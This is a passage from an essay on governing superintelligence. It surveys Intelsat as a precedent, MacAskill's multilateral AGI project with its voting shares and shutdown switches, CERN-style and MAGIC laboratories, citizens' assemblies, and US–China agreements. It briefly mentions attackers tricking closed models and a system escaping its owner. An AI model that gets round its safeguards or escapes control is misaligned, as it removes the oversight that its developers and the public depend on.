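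Naam expects software intrusions to get worse for a while, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do. He thinks defenders have the advantage in the long run if they can get good AI. He adds that many current attacks come from people who have tricked closed commercial models, so keeping a model closed does not stop attackers from using it. He thinks several competing companies are much less risky than one, and that models anyone can download reduce the risk of a monopoly further. He would also like developers to use one another's AIs to check their own.

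Having several owners can protect against tyranny, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If the owner of the only powerful system turns out to be a tyrant, nobody has a comparable system to resist with, but if there are five owners, the other four do. Having more developers therefore helps when the main danger is that an owner will abuse a system that works, and hurts when the main danger is that a system will escape its owner. Naam accepts that this distinction matters, and says he would change his mind if he believed that a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. People who want a joint project usually believe that about superintelligence, so much of their dispute with him is about facts rather than about what is worth protecting.

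### How Intelsat shared a satellite system

The best-documented model for a joint project is Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, examines what the builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could learn from Intelsat. AGI here means AI that roughly matches the most capable humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work.

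The United States could have built the satellites alone. It had the technology, and COMSAT, the private company Congress had created for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors. But the American government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and imposing a system on others would have undermined that. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they couldn't, and negotiated for the best terms they could get. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements.

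Members invested money and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to the technical information, and the right to run their own ground stations. A member country's companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system.

Each member's share of the vote depended on how much international telephone traffic it was expected to have. The United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. It could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed at least one European vote. On some of these matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members still hadn't agreed after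 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply all the extra votes, so the Europeans could only delay a launch.

In practice most decisions were unanimous. The members may have wanted the same things, or the smaller ones may have seen no point in voting against a country that would win anyway. The satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

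The members had to agree about orbits, prices and contracts, but not about morality. Franco's Spain, where divorce was illegal, joined early on, and so did Vatican City and Denmark. All three could use the same satellite because it carried whatever signals its users sent, and each government decided what its own broadcasters could show. A superintelligence would answer the dying woman itself, whereas a satellite would only carry her telephone call to someone who did.

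The members' armed forces also built separate satellite systems, which kept the most dangerous uses out of the project. A joint superintelligence project could hardly allow this, because if each member kept a military version at home, the project would lose the monopoly that was supposed to end the race.

When the members renegotiated, the United States gave up much of its control. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, its vote could not exceed 40%, and management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. This gives some hope that a dominant country will keep its promise to share power later. But a superintelligence might give a country the means to defy everyone else, which satellites didn't do for the United States. Intelsat also lasted only while its members needed it. After cheaper competitors appeared and the Cold War ended, it became a private company in 2001.

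### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill used the history to draw up a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would pay companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence.

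Votes would follow ownership.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that agree to stop training frontier models | 10% |
| Later investors | 23% |

The United States could make most decisions by itself. Major ones, including what the system should value, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could therefore block any set of values alone, and so could any four other founders. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands all allow assisted dying in most or all of their territory. Together they would be just enough founders to stop the project from telling its system to urge every patient against it. To have the system help with assisted dying, they would need the United States and at least one more founder to agree.

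Companies could buy some of the last 23% of the shares, but only countries would vote. MacAskill gives the American share of the votes as 52%. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the shares that countries owned, the American share would be 52/77, or about 68%. The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the rule requiring five other founders would restrain it.

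The other founders would also have physical means of control. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If engineers can manage it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These precautions would help most before the system was running. A working model has to be decrypted somewhere, and a government with soldiers around the building might be able to copy the model or disable the switch.

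Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, a share of the ownership and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI products. In the racing model, the benefits would lower enmity, because a country that lost the race would still gain something. The effect of threatening to cut off trade is harder to judge, because it might convince China that it had to win. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse to found the project with China.

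He admits that this membership is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep a single country from deciding everything. The project would speed AI up at first, because he wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The resulting lead would give it time to slow down or pause at the most dangerous points, but only if nine governments that had just spent a trillion dollars or more were willing to do so.

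### A constitution with several authors

MacAskill told Wiblin that concentrated power is the main worry about a multilateral project. He still thinks such a project would be safer than an American one, because any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, while five are unlikely to do so together. If several countries wrote the AI's constitution, each would also want it to say that the AI will not help anyone stage a coup in one of the others. This would make the AI less likely to be loyal to a single head of state.

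Suppose each of five democracies has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, independently of the rest. The chance that all five do is about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one does is 67%. The constitution would therefore probably have to withstand one authoritarian member, and the hardest case would be a member with 52% of the votes and half the data centres. The chances may not be independent, because a movement that wins in one country often inspires imitators abroad.

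The argument's strength is that it doesn't require anyone to be virtuous or to agree about ethics. Neither Japan nor the United States wants a machine that obeys only the other's leader, so they can agree to rule that out in the constitution even if they disagree about the rest of it. However, mutual suspicion protects only the project's members, who might happily agree to use the system against a country outside it.

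Some company leaders say they would accept such an arrangement. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that he would give up the technology "to the right combination of governments". He then said he was unsure about handing it over but favoured some kind of joint governance by elected governments, which he expected to take years. Obsolete objects that a democratic process would have started by asking people whether they wanted anyone to build such a machine.

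### A shared laboratory

Other designs are based on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each member state has one vote on its council, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and some members pay less than 1%. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. Members don't need to agree about morality, because running a particle accelerator doesn't require them to settle moral questions such as abortion.

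The rule about publishing is the hardest to copy. If a laboratory published a superintelligence, anyone with enough computers could run it and change its values. CERN is a better model for a project that studies safety without building the system. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggests such a project, which would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. Companies might be reluctant to share their models with it, and it might take safety researchers away from the companies that need them. States with opposite moralities could all use its findings, just as rival airlines use the same research on metal fatigue.

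*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes much further. Only one highly secure laboratory in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. They would support the laboratory together and share the benefits fairly, while companies could continue to make narrow AI for particular tasks. The proposal does not address whether governments would accept the moratorium or what rules would enforce it. A single laboratory would end both the race and the curse, since no one else could release advanced AI. It would also make the members' moral disagreements harder to escape, because every country would have to live with the same system.

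By June 2026 Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, was arguing in Persuasion that the only solution is an international ban on superintelligence. He thinks such a ban is enforceable for now because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and the data centres are visible in satellite images. Within a few years, better algorithms and hardware might make a superintelligence cheap enough to build in secret. If so, a joint laboratory would face the same deadline, because it too depends on stopping everybody else from building one.

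### Letting people chosen by lot set the pace

All these designs give power to governments or experts. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes that a global citizens' assembly decide how fast frontier AI develops. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI laboratories and national governments.

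She and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. If any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the hare. The stag stands for AI that develops slowly enough to be safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. On this view, rivals need to be able to see that the others are slowing down too, but they don't need a world government to force them all to do it.

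Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of slowing down expects 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from slowing down, which is less than 3, so it races. If inspections raise its confidence to 90%, it expects 3.6 and slows down. But if racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5, because the winner could impose its values permanently, the country races even when it is certain that its rival will slow down, so better inspections would not change its choice. Whether the AI race is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on how much each side wants its own morality to prevail, which is what enmity measures in the racing model.

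Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Landemore and Tang think this could provide some of the necessary inspection, but a rival won't trust evaluators who are brought in by a laboratory and apply its definition of danger. They want a witness that all sides find credible.

Landemore usually recommends assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. In *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, she explains that everyone gets one lottery ticket, and that the organisers pay members for their time and provide experts and facilitators. If organisers drew 1,000 people from the whole world this way, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. An American would then have no more influence than anyone else, whereas MacAskill's plan would give the United States 52% of the votes.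 But according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, so the United States might ignore an assembly in which it had 4% of the seats.

A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a broader plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and the answers would produce a draft global constitution within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions with each other. National assemblies and referendums would follow, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. She wants the first stage to report where regions differ, for example between Western concerns about individual privacy and the greater emphasis in Africa and India on development and control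 of data.

She recognises that the chatbots could distort the answers. The Economist compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey and found that some were more secular or individualist than any society. She also accepts that the respondents would not be representative, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. A superintelligence that had locked in the first draft might not permit such corrections.

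The constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with no court to enforce it. Landemore expects defectors to be penalised in other ways, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable arrangements for buying chips. Only the governments and companies that control the research and the chips could impose these penalties, so an assembly independent of them would still need their help.

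An assembly may also be the wrong body for some decisions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. Assemblies are too slow to handle an emergency, though they could decide beforehand what officials may do in one. They also lack the specialist knowledge to find out why a system has failed. Setting the pace of AI requires both judgment about acceptable risk and specialist knowledge. Ordinary people can judge what chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for a cure for cancer, but they would depend on experts to estimate that chance.

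The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* attacks rule by lot more broadly, accusing Landemore of trying to rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it". People who aren't selected can't vote out the assembly's members. This objection is more serious when an assembly replaces a parliament than when it advises several governments that would otherwise have consulted nobody. In a global assembly, a member from a dictatorship may also be afraid to disagree with her government, even if she was chosen at random.

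No global citizens' assembly governs AI yet. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that people were setting up a global assembly, but its first subject would be climate. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by dozens of organisations, calls for international AI negotiations to include citizens' assemblies.

### What governments and companies have agreed so far

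In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. This may be the most relevant agreement between rival governments. Because it concerns who controls those decisions, the two governments did not have to agree on when a nuclear war would be justified. It was a political statement, not a treaty, so it doesn't legally bind either of them.

In September 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on Washington to support an international slowdown, and Amodei published his own proposal for one. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) describes how little agreement followed. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because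 Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. His proposal would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, so the slowdown would end if they lost that lead.

Later that month the American government and the companies agreed on something more modest, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord deals with safety procedures and lets each company choose its system's values. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

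Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Beijing's statement described the talks simply as an AI dialogue. The agreement could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either side to build anything more slowly or more safely.

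The UN General Assembly created a wider forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. All member states can take part, including those that MacAskill's plan leaves out. It too is a place to talk and can't bind anyone. In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international body, but their appeal doesn't commit any government to creating one.

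None of these agreements settles what a superintelligence should value. Rivals would also need a way to check on one another before they could safely rely on a stronger agreement about control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that a deal between the United States and China can't depend on goodwill, because each side would suspect the other of hiding a data centre. If inspectors could account for the great majority of chips, any hidden data centre would be too small to be a serious threat.

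Kokotajlo thinks it is relatively easy to track where chips are and whether they are switched on. It is harder to tell whether a chip is training a new model, which the deal might forbid, or running an old one, which it might allow. Doing this without exposing state secrets to a rival's inspectors is harder still, and he wants much more funding for research into devices that could do it.
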